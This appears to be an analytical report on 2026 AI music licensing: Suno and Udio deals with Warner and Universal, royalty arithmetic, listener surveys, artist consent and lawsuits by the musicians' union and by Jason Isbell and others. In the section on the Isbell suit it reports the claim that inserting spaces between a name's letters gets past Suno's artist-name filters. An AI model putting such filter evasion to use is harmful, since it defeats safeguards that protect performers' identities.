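What these customers pay is mostly secret. Suno's payments are the easiest to estimate because outsiders know roughly how big the company is. Complete Music Update's *Lucian is the hostess with the mostess* (2026) put it at 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual revenue in March, or $12.50 per subscriber a month. In September Kyncl put the number of subscribers at "more than 2 million", so $300 million is still a reasonable starting point.

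The share of revenue that Suno pays its music partners isn't public, so the table below shows results for several possible rates. It assumes that Warner gets half of the total, which is a guess, and that the rest goes to BMG, Believe and others. For scale, *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026* (Boles, 2026) gives Warner's revenue for the year to 30 September as $7.437 billion.

| Assumed royalty rate | Suno pays all partners, per year | Warner's half | Warner's half as a share of its revenue |
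|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | $15 million | 0.2% |
| 20% | $60 million | $30 million | 0.4% |
| 30% | $90 million | $45 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | $150 million | $75 million | 1.0% |
| 70% | $210 million | $105 million | 1.4% |

These are small amounts for Warner. Boles reports estimates, based on Warner's annual filing, that Spotify paid Warner about $1.56 billion in the same year and YouTube paid it about $1.04 billion. YouTube's payments grew by roughly $235 million that year, which is more than Warner would receive if it got 70% of Suno's revenue. If Suno paid out 30% of its revenue and half of that went to Warner, Suno would need about 69 million subscribers at its current average price to pay Warner as much as Spotify does.

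The comparison looks similar for the industry as a whole. Spotify says it paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, according to the International Bar Association's *Music matters*. At a 30% rate, Suno's payments to all its partners would be less than 1% of that.

A small loss elsewhere could also cancel out the gain. Spotify, YouTube and Apple together provide about 45% of Warner's revenue, or $3.3 billion. If AI songs drew away 1.4% of that money, Warner would lose slightly more than it gets from Suno at the 30% rate. A label might therefore sensibly accept a lower fee from a closed platform, which keeps its songs in-house, than from an open one, which lets users release them elsewhere.

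The same arithmetic may help explain why Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. A year of Suno's payments at 30% would be close to the maximum infringement damages in their first lawsuit alone, but every partner would share those payments, and the two labels' second lawsuit covers more than a hundred times as many recordings. They could win much less than the maximum, or nothing. But a modest annual fee isn't obviously worth more to them than the claims they would have to give up, particularly if Suno won't stop offering downloads.

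### One-off payments now, recurring fees later

A settlement is usually a single payment for past use, while a licence can bring in money every year. AI companies will be customers in the ordinary sense only if they provide the labels with recurring licence income, and the labels have reported very little of it so far.

Universal's results for the last quarter of 2025 included what it called a "compensatory payment" under a licensing agreement with an AI music platform. Complete Music Update describes this as the only confirmed money from AI in the results. Matt Ellis, Universal's chief financial officer, named neither the platform nor the amount. The platform was probably Udio, whose October 2025 agreement with Universal included a payment to settle their lawsuit. Universal's 2025 revenue was €12.5 billion.

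Warner reported a $12 million "digital revenue settlement" for the same quarter, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG generated $1.84bn in calendar Q4* (2026). An AI company may have paid it, since Warner had settled with both Udio and Suno in November, but a dispute with an ordinary streaming service could produce the same entry. The money shouldn't be counted as AI income without knowing who paid it. It was less than 1% of the quarter's revenue.

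Warner has said more about how it expects to earn money from its AI licences. When an analyst asked in February 2026 how the licences worked, Kyncl described flexible models based on consumption, according to Barchart's *5 must read analyst questions from Warner Music Group’s Q4 earnings call*. Armin Zerza, Warner's chief financial officer, repeated that he expected the deals to bring in material revenue starting the following year.

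Lind (2026) reports in *The Biz* that Warner then had its first $2 billion quarter. Suno's revenue sharing can't have contributed much, because Suno launched v6 only about three weeks before the quarter ended. At the 30% rate, Warner's half for those weeks would have been about $2.6 million.

Universal has given investors two timetables. In March Nash said that AI could become a significant opportunity around the end of the decade and into the next. In October Grainge said he expected the AI partnerships to start making real money in 2027, according to Digimuziek's *Universal-baas heeft de blues ‘AI-slop vervuilt de hitlijsten’* (2026). Both can be true if the first fees are small. Meanwhile, Universal's quarterly revenue rose almost 12% to €3.39 billion because of higher prices, more streaming subscribers and the purchase of the music company Downtown.

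Investors don't seem to be counting on AI companies as customers yet. Universal's shares fell to a record low of €17.83 the day after the March call, and by late October they were down about 30% since the start of the year. Digimuziek attributes the decline partly to fear that AI music will take a growing share of listening time. Universal's decision in March to shelve plans for a US stock market listing may also have contributed.

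The optimistic case depends more on what Spotify and others might sell than on Suno. Kyncl told staff that the new income would grow as Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability AI launched services that let fans remix music. In October 2025 Nash told investors that at least 20% of streaming subscribers were potential buyers of a more expensive tier, and that AI would be an important part of new products. If 20% of Spotify's 290 million subscribers paid an extra $4 to $5 a month, Spotify would take in another $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion a year before paying for the music. Even a 30% share of that would be close to $1 billion.

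Complete Music Update is rightly sceptical of the 20% figure. When Universal presented it in 2024, the improved offer consisted of things like better sound, exclusive content and early access, and people who would pay for those may not want to remix anything. There is better evidence that some listeners will pay more for a premium tier in general, though it isn't about AI either. Music Business Worldwide reports that 12% of paying users at Tencent Music, China's biggest music streaming company, were on a tier that cost five times the normal price.

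### What listeners say about AI music

Angelo's second claim is harder to test. The best experiment would be to give a remix tool to a random half of a group of fans and compare the two halves' attitudes a few months later. Universal doesn't appear to have published anything like this, and neither the planned fan platform nor Starstruck has opened. Most of the available evidence comes from Universal's own surveys, which measure opinions at only one point in time. Universal also has a financial interest in the results.

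In October 2025 Nash described research on music fans in the US. Half were "very interested" in AI as part of their experience of music. They wanted it to help them discover songs and organise playlists, and they ranked simulated artists last. Nash doesn't seem to have said how many people took part.

Universal presented a larger survey in March 2026, covering 28,000 people in 13 countries. Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026) gives these results:

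- 79% of consumers said human creativity was essential to music
- 69% of people who stream music were uninterested in AI artists, and 11% were interested
- 76% wanted clear labels on AI-generated music
- 67% wanted to be able to filter it out entirely

At first sight, remixing attracted more interest. Among people open to AI in music, 30% were interested in using it to remix, reinterpret or personalise songs, 33% in using it to restore old recordings or remix them into new formats, and 35% in personalised playlists and other customisation.

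Complete Music Update found in Universal's slides that Nash's figures on interest came from a subgroup of 8,988 people whom the researchers had already selected for being open to AI. If the 30% refers to the same subgroup, it represents about 2,700 people, or just under 10% of the full sample, which is close to the 11% who were interested in AI artists. The comparison is rough, because the two percentages have different bases and some people outside the subgroup might enjoy remixing too. But it makes Universal's claim that people want AI remixes and nobody wants AI artists look much weaker.

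Nash also didn't share the question wording or the definition of AI-generated music that respondents saw. Someone who imagines a fake band may answer very differently from someone who imagines a real singer using software to clean up a vocal.

In the US, where awareness of AI was highest, nearly three quarters of respondents wanted to filter out AI-generated music, compared with 67% overall. This is weak evidence against the idea that people will like AI more as they get to know it, since awareness isn't the same as hands-on use and countries differ in many other ways.

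It also isn't clear that people object to AI music because they don't understand it. Someone may know how a generator works and still think human creativity is essential to music. A fan could enjoy spending an evening turning Ines's chorus into reggae and still want people to write the songs. That would suit Universal, which wants fans to pay for remixes of its artists and has no interest in making fans like artificial artists more.

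The fans who try these services will also mostly be people who already like the idea. A new app from ElevenLabs or Udio will probably attract people like the few who already use AI music generators, so if its users think well of AI, they may have done so before they tried it. Spotify's tool could reach more sceptical listeners, but they would still have to pay to use it.

Licensing might reassure people more than remixing songs does. According to Complete Music Update, more than 70% of Universal's respondents insisted on transparency, protection from deepfakes and licensed training data. A company can offer all three even to listeners who never remix a song, but Universal and ElevenLabs haven't yet offered them the assurance of licensed training data.

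Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people play. Bain & Company's *In an AI age people still want the radio star* describes the Velvet Sundown, a "band" that got more than 1 million streams on Spotify within weeks, before the public learned that AI had generated its music, pictures and biography. Some of those listeners would presumably have told Universal that they had no interest in AI artists.

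### Grainge wants to pay AI tracks less

On Universal's earnings call in late October 2026, Grainge said that more than 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks were arriving on streaming services each day, up from about 10,000 in early 2025. *Lucian Grainge lobt Frank Briegmann vor internationalen Investoren* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that he said the number was rising faster than the industry's safeguards. Deezer has published a similar trend for its own service, from about 10,000 a day in January 2025 to more than 50,000 that November and nearly 75,000 at one point in 2026.

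Grainge cited the blues, where he said AI acts not clearly labeled as such accounted for up to five of the ten highest-ranked albums on some large streaming services. Digimuziek adds that an album by Eddie Dalton, an AI singer in the style of Otis Redding, entered Billboard's blues chart at number one in April and stayed there for ten weeks. It also notes that the chart is small, so fairly modest sales are enough for a high position.

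Grainge wants streaming services to change how they pay. He argued that AI tracks made unethically should never earn money on the same basis as music with real and lasting demand. Most services pool their subscription income and divide it according to each track's share of total plays, so every play of an AI track slightly reduces what other tracks earn.

Suppose a service divides $1 million among tracks in proportion to their plays. Human-made tracks get 970 million plays, including 1 million for Ines's recording, "The Last Tram to Elsmere", and AI tracks get 30 million. Her recording would earn $1,000, down from the $1,031 it would earn without the AI tracks.

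Most of that loss disappears if the service catches fraud. People who upload AI tracks in bulk often use bots to play them. Deezer says AI music gets only 1% to 3% of its streams and that it flags 85% of those as fraudulent and doesn't pay for them, according to AllMind's *Deezer*. If the service in the example did the same, Ines's recording would earn $1,026, so she would lose $5 instead of $31. Deezer's figures imply that real people playing AI music account for less than half a percent of its streams, which matches what Nash told investors in March.

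Nash also said then that Universal's streaming contracts already exclude purely AI-generated music when calculating what its artists earn, and that AI was not materially reducing Universal's revenue. It is a little odd that Universal played down the problem in March and demanded new payment rules for it in October. Uploads rose from 60,000 to 90,000 a day in between, which may explain some of the change. Musicians whose labels or distributors don't have Universal's protection may also have more reason to worry.

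Licensed remix services would do little about any of this. A closed platform keeps its own output off Spotify, so it doesn't add to the 90,000 tracks, but it doesn't remove any of them. Someone who uploads thousands of songs to collect royalties has no use for a service that logs every remix and forbids downloads. They can use an open-weights model or pay for a tool that lets them release what they make.

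Some of those tools are licensed too. Suno's paying subscribers can put v6 songs on streaming services, and so can ElevenLabs customers on most paid plans. Monthly download limits slow bulk uploading somewhat, but a person can open several accounts. A licence therefore changes who gets paid when someone makes a song, but it may not reduce the number of songs.

Licensing could help more with the payment rule that Grainge wants. To pay less for tracks made unethically, a streaming service must know which tool made each track. Software that only detects AI can't necessarily identify the tool, but a watermark from a licensed generator could. Services might then pay the normal rate for watermarked tracks and less for other AI music, which would give uploaders a reason to choose licensed tools. The labels would first have to agree on which tools count as ethical. Warner helped develop v6 and shares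 in its revenue, while Universal is asking a court to treat it as a product of stolen recordings.

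## Can artists refuse, and are they paid?

AI companies sign their licences with labels and publishers, and the musicians on the records usually aren't parties to them. Universal and ElevenLabs refer to "participating" artists and songwriters who will be "fairly compensated". What those terms mean for each musician depends largely on the contract she signed with her label, perhaps decades ago.

### Why a label may not need to ask

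A label that owns a recording can generally license it without the performer's agreement. Some performers never held the copyright. In January 2026 federal judge Denise Cote dismissed a lawsuit by the hip-hop duo Salt-N-Pepa, who wanted Universal to return the rights to their hits. She found nothing in their 1986 contracts to show that they had ever owned the recordings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Salt-N-Pepa’s Copyright-Clawback Row With Universal Is Dismissed* (2026). The case wasn't about AI, but musicians in the same position have no copyright they could use to block a training licence.

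Some established artists still limit what the label can do by negotiating a right to approve certain uses, such as remixes or advertisements. If Ines's contract lets her approve remixes, she can probably keep "The Last Tram to Elsmere" off a fan platform. But the clause may not let her refuse AI training, because training produces no new version of the track.

Labels seem to want clearer permission to use recordings for AI training. Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* cites an April report that clauses granting it had begun to appear in record contracts, particularly in Germany and France. The labels may doubt that their older contracts cover AI training, or their lawyers may just be careful.

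Owning a recording also doesn't give a label the right to use the performer's identity. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on an artists' rights blog, argues that this holds even for work for hire, where the law treats the label as the recording's author. That seems correct by default, but an artist can sign that right away, so a broadly worded contract or opt-in form could cover her voice too.

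### Opting in to training, remixes and voices

The clearest public promises from Universal and Warner concern voices. What they have said about training is much vaguer:

| Use | Universal | Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Udio's new service will use "authorized and licensed" music; the ElevenLabs announcement doesn't mention training | Warner chose which music to give Suno and doesn't appear to have said whether it asked artists |
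| Remixing | Artists opt in on Udio; ElevenLabs will use music by "participating" artists | Artists opt in on Udio; Suno has promised opt-in products |
| Imitating a voice | Artists decide on Udio; ElevenLabs' rule is unclear | Artists decide on Udio and Suno |

Warner's list of what artists control on Suno does not include recordings. The term "authorized" music also leaves it unclear whether artists can refuse, because the label may be the one that authorizes it.

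Artists could also be counted as "participating" because they never answered a letter opting them in. In June 2026 more than 30 groups representing artists, songwriters and managers said that major labels and publishers were writing to people under contract, telling them they would be opted in to AI uses by default. The groups' open letter, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, published by the European Music Managers Alliance, also says that new signings are being offered AI clauses as a standard condition. The groups don't name the companies or say how many people have received such letters, and there is no public evidence that Universal is recruiting artists for ElevenLabs this way.

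Artists also need to know that consent to training is hard to reverse, which is a good reason to ask for it separately. A company can remove Ines's track from a remix service the afternoon she withdraws. If she withdraws from training, it can leave her recording out of its next model, but the current model was already trained on it, and retraining without one track would cost far more than the track is worth.

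### From the AI company to the artist

Money from an AI licence normally goes to the label first. The label works out each recording's share, applies the percentage in the artist's contract, and credits the result against any unrecouped balance. Publishers pay songwriters separately.

Suppose Ines's contract gives her 25% of what her label earns from licensing her recordings and says nothing about settlements or shares. The label receives four kinds of income from AI companies:

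| What the label receives | What it can trace to her track | What Ines earns |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties of 5 cents per remix | $10,000 from 200,000 remixes | $2,500 |
| A $20 million advance, of which remixes by all fans use up $12 million | None of the remaining $8 million | Nothing more, unless the label shares the $8 million |
| A $50 million settlement covering 100,000 recordings | $500, if it divides the money equally | $125, if it treats the money as licensing income |
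| A $15 million profit on shares | Nothing | Nothing, unless the label shares the profit |

Ines has earned $2,625. If the label still has $3,000 of her costs to recoup, it keeps that money and has $375 left to recoup. For an artist early in her career, a promise to pay AI income regardless of unrecouped costs could be worth more than a higher percentage.

How to divide the settlement money is the question most open to dispute. The label could deduct its legal costs first, or divide the money by plays instead of equally, which would favour stars. It could also pay only for the recordings named in the lawsuit, even though the settlement covers many more. The ElevenLabs agreement may not raise this problem, because Universal hadn't sued ElevenLabs. But if it includes an advance or shares, it would raise the same questions about how to divide money that no single track earned.

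The labels have promised in general terms to share AI income. Axios reported Kyncl's promise that Warner's artists and songwriters will share in Suno's subscription revenue, but that doesn't settle what happens to any payment for past copying. A Universal spokesperson said that the company makes responsible AI licences to ensure that artists and songwriters "are compensated", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*. Neither statement gives a percentage or deals with recoupment.

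### The musicians' union sues Universal and Warner

Ines has a contract that gives her a percentage. Bruno, who played drums on her track, got a union fee for the session but has no general right to a share of what the label earns from the recording. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents about 70,000 professional musicians in the US and Canada, says that Universal and Warner owe money to musicians like him. It sued both companies in federal court in New York on 5 June 2026.

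The AFM relies on the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, its collective contract with the major labels. The contract covers instrumentalists, arrangers, orchestrators and copyists. Under Article 21(a), as quoted in the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), a label that uses a record made under the contract since January 1954 "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement" must pay the musicians again. It owes them what they would have earned under the union agreement for that other purpose. For example, a label that puts Bruno's drumming in a film would pay him the union's film rates, as if he had recorded for the film.

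The label must also notify the union, identifying the recording, the artists on it, the intended use and the company receiving the licence.

The AFM argues that training a model and generating music with it are new uses. It says Universal broke the contract by licensing recordings to Udio, and Warner by licensing recordings to Udio and Suno, without paying the musicians or telling the union which recordings were involved. The union believes thousands of the licensed recordings fall under the contract. It wants the court to declare a breach and award damages, and it seeks a share of both the settlement money and the continuing licence income, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit*. It isn't asking the court to cancel the licences or give musicians a veto. Sony isn't a defendant because it hasn't settled with either AI company.

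Universal and Warner reply that Article 21(a) sets the payment by reference to another union agreement, and that no union agreement covers AI. Universal's lawyers wrote that a payment "measured by an agreement that does not exist is no payment at all". Warner adds that Suno's and Udio's platforms didn't exist when the parties signed the contract in March 2023. Warner also denies any duty to notify the union where no agreement covers the use, and accuses the AFM of trying to win in court what it should get by bargaining.

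At a hearing on 21 July, the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that neither the contract nor any other agreement sets a rate for AI. Judge Edgardo Ramos asked why the labels shouldn't pay the musicians if they were profiting from the music, but also compared the dispute to sampling in rap, which unions, artists and labels eventually settled by negotiation. Universal's lawyer agreed with the judge's summary that the musicians may be entitled to something and that the company must work out the amount with the union.

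That exchange makes the labels' position look less extreme than some critics suggest. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the union accuses the labels of hypocrisy for suing in 2024 on the ground that AI harms human creators, then claiming those creators were entitled to nothing once the licences were signed. Universal argues that this contract doesn't yet entitle them to anything, though the result for Bruno so far is the same.

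The union filed its main reply on 4 September. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, it argued that Article 21(a) can reasonably be read in more than one way, which should be enough to let the case proceed at this stage. It also pointed to the contract's existing rates for sampling as a possible price. The contract describes sampling as encoding part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song.

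The sampling argument seems weak for training, because a model doesn't normally play back Bruno's drumming. It fits remixes and mashups much better, because a fan who puts his drum part under somebody else's chorus is doing something close to sampling in the ordinary sense. The union has also argued that AI-generated music may end up in films or on streaming services, where rates already exist. That argument could help the union with Suno's songs but not with Udio's, which users can no longer export from the platform.

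The union's strongest claim is probably the one about notice. A label can say which recordings it licensed without knowing what they should cost, and the AFM argues that without a notice requirement, a company could escape liability by not disclosing a new use. Winning on notice alone would not get Bruno paid, but the union would learn whether his work was in the deal and could use that information in bargaining.

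Ramos has paused the exchange of evidence, and the two sides were due to finish their written arguments on whether to dismiss the case by 11 September. Houghton notes that Universal and Warner might have to disclose their confidential AI licences if Ramos lets the case continue. No ruling appears to have become public by early December.

The AFM is negotiating the next version of the contract with all three majors and Disney's Hollywood Records. It launched a public campaign shortly before talks were due to resume on 3 November. *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the union now wants musicians to be able to refuse both AI training on their playing and synthetic copies of it, which goes well beyond the lawsuit. Neither side appears to have announced a result.

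The lawsuit doesn't name ElevenLabs, and the union filed the current version almost seven weeks before Universal signed with the company. But that version refers to recordings covered by any future Universal arrangement with "similar AI music services". If the AFM wins, or negotiates an AI rate, Universal may well have to pay session musicians for some uses of their work on the planned fan platform.

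### Isbell and other musicians sue Suno over their identities

Other musicians have sued an AI company without their labels. On 31 August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, the rock singer David Lowery, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle filed a proposed class action against Suno in federal court in Boston. They rely on the right of publicity in several states and on Illinois' voiceprint law. They make no copyright claim, so the case doesn't depend on who owns their recordings.

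In *Class Action Complaint*, Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) argue that a musician's name alone retrieves a stored representation of that person in Suno. Their evidence comes from prompts containing only the name. They report that "Jason Isbell" produced a song in his genre, Americana, with fingerpicked acoustic guitar and a male singer who they say imitates him. The prompt "buddy guy" produced electric Chicago blues from two different Suno models, with vocals they associate with the musician Buddy Guy.

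Suno says that it doesn't use artists' names as a category of training data and that filters block them in prompts. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*, the musicians reply that Suno accepts names, that putting spaces between the letters of a name can defeat the filters, and that marketers paid by Suno teach customers to get around them.

The tests are good evidence that Suno accepted some names and linked them to suitable styles, but weaker evidence that it stored anybody's voice, because software could link Buddy Guy to Chicago blues from ordinary text. The Isbell song was called "Paper Bell" and came with a picture of a paper bell, which looks more like a play on his surname than a use of information about him. The musicians also allege that Suno measured singers' pitch, resonance and breathing, and they will probably need internal documents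 to prove it. They ran their tests on models older than v6, which Suno released in September.

The musicians want Suno to hand over profits from the alleged conduct and stop using musicians' voices, names and identifying traits without consent. They don't claim to own a genre or a style. They put the total at stake above $5 million, the threshold for bringing this kind of case in federal court, and give no other figure.

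If they win, an AI company with a label's licence could still need the performer's permission to build a product around her identity. Isbell and colleagues say the identity right stays with the performer unless she licenses it separately. They cite as evidence Warner's deal with Suno, which gives participating artists control over their names and voices but gives musicians outside the deal no such protection.

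Independent musicians are also suing over copyright. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists’ proposed class action against Suno* describes one of two related cases against Suno and Udio, on behalf of artists, songwriters and producers whose work has appeared on streaming services since January 2021. Many of them have no major label to sue for them, or to license their work and pay them a share.

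### Do licences give artists more control?

Artists' groups initially welcomed Universal's deal with Udio, with reservations. Jordan Bromley, a board member of the Music Artists Coalition and a partner at Manatt, said in 2025 that the group was "cautiously optimistic but insistent on details". By June 2026 the coalition had signed the open letter against default opt-ins, so any details its members had seen by then apparently hadn't reassured them.

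The groups want companies to ask for active consent to each specific use, and artists to be able to refuse without penalty. They also want to know what percentage goes to the creator, the label and the AI company, how long a permission lasts and how to withdraw it. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the UK's Music Managers Forum, said "These rights are not yours to sell" and that creators, who had stood with the industry in insisting that AI companies ask first, now wanted "the same courtesy" from labels and publishers (Complete Music Update, 2026).

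That claim is too strong under US copyright law for a recording that a label owns outright. It is much more accurate for voices and likenesses, or for European performers who have kept some of their rights. The groups' objection to making AI clauses a condition of signing doesn't depend on who owns the rights. A new artist may have only one offer, and if it includes an AI clause, she can refuse the clause only by giving up the record deal.

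The labels answer that licensing gives artists more control than unlicensed training does. This is true compared with what Suno did before its licences. A licensed service can exclude artists who refuse, block imitations of their voices and pay them each time somebody remixes their songs. Few artists could get those terms alone, but a major label can threaten a lawsuit worth billions.

But a label can also license only the artists who agree. Merlin's members and Kobalt gave their artists a choice about training, which casts doubt on the label executive's claim in 2025 that going back to artists about each use would be impossible. Asking artists is slower and leaves gaps in the catalogue. It should be fairly easy for a remix platform built around well-known artists, because there are far fewer of them and the label's staff already deal with them or their managers.

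Even a real choice about training may not help an individual musician much. A model trained on a million recordings will be about as good without Ines's, so if she refuses, she gives up the payment and still has to compete with the model's songs. Refusing works better when musicians do it as a group, which is one reason the AFM's negotiations could matter more to Bruno than an opt-in form. Ines has more bargaining power over her voice, because ElevenLabs can't sign someone else and offer fans a convincing substitute.
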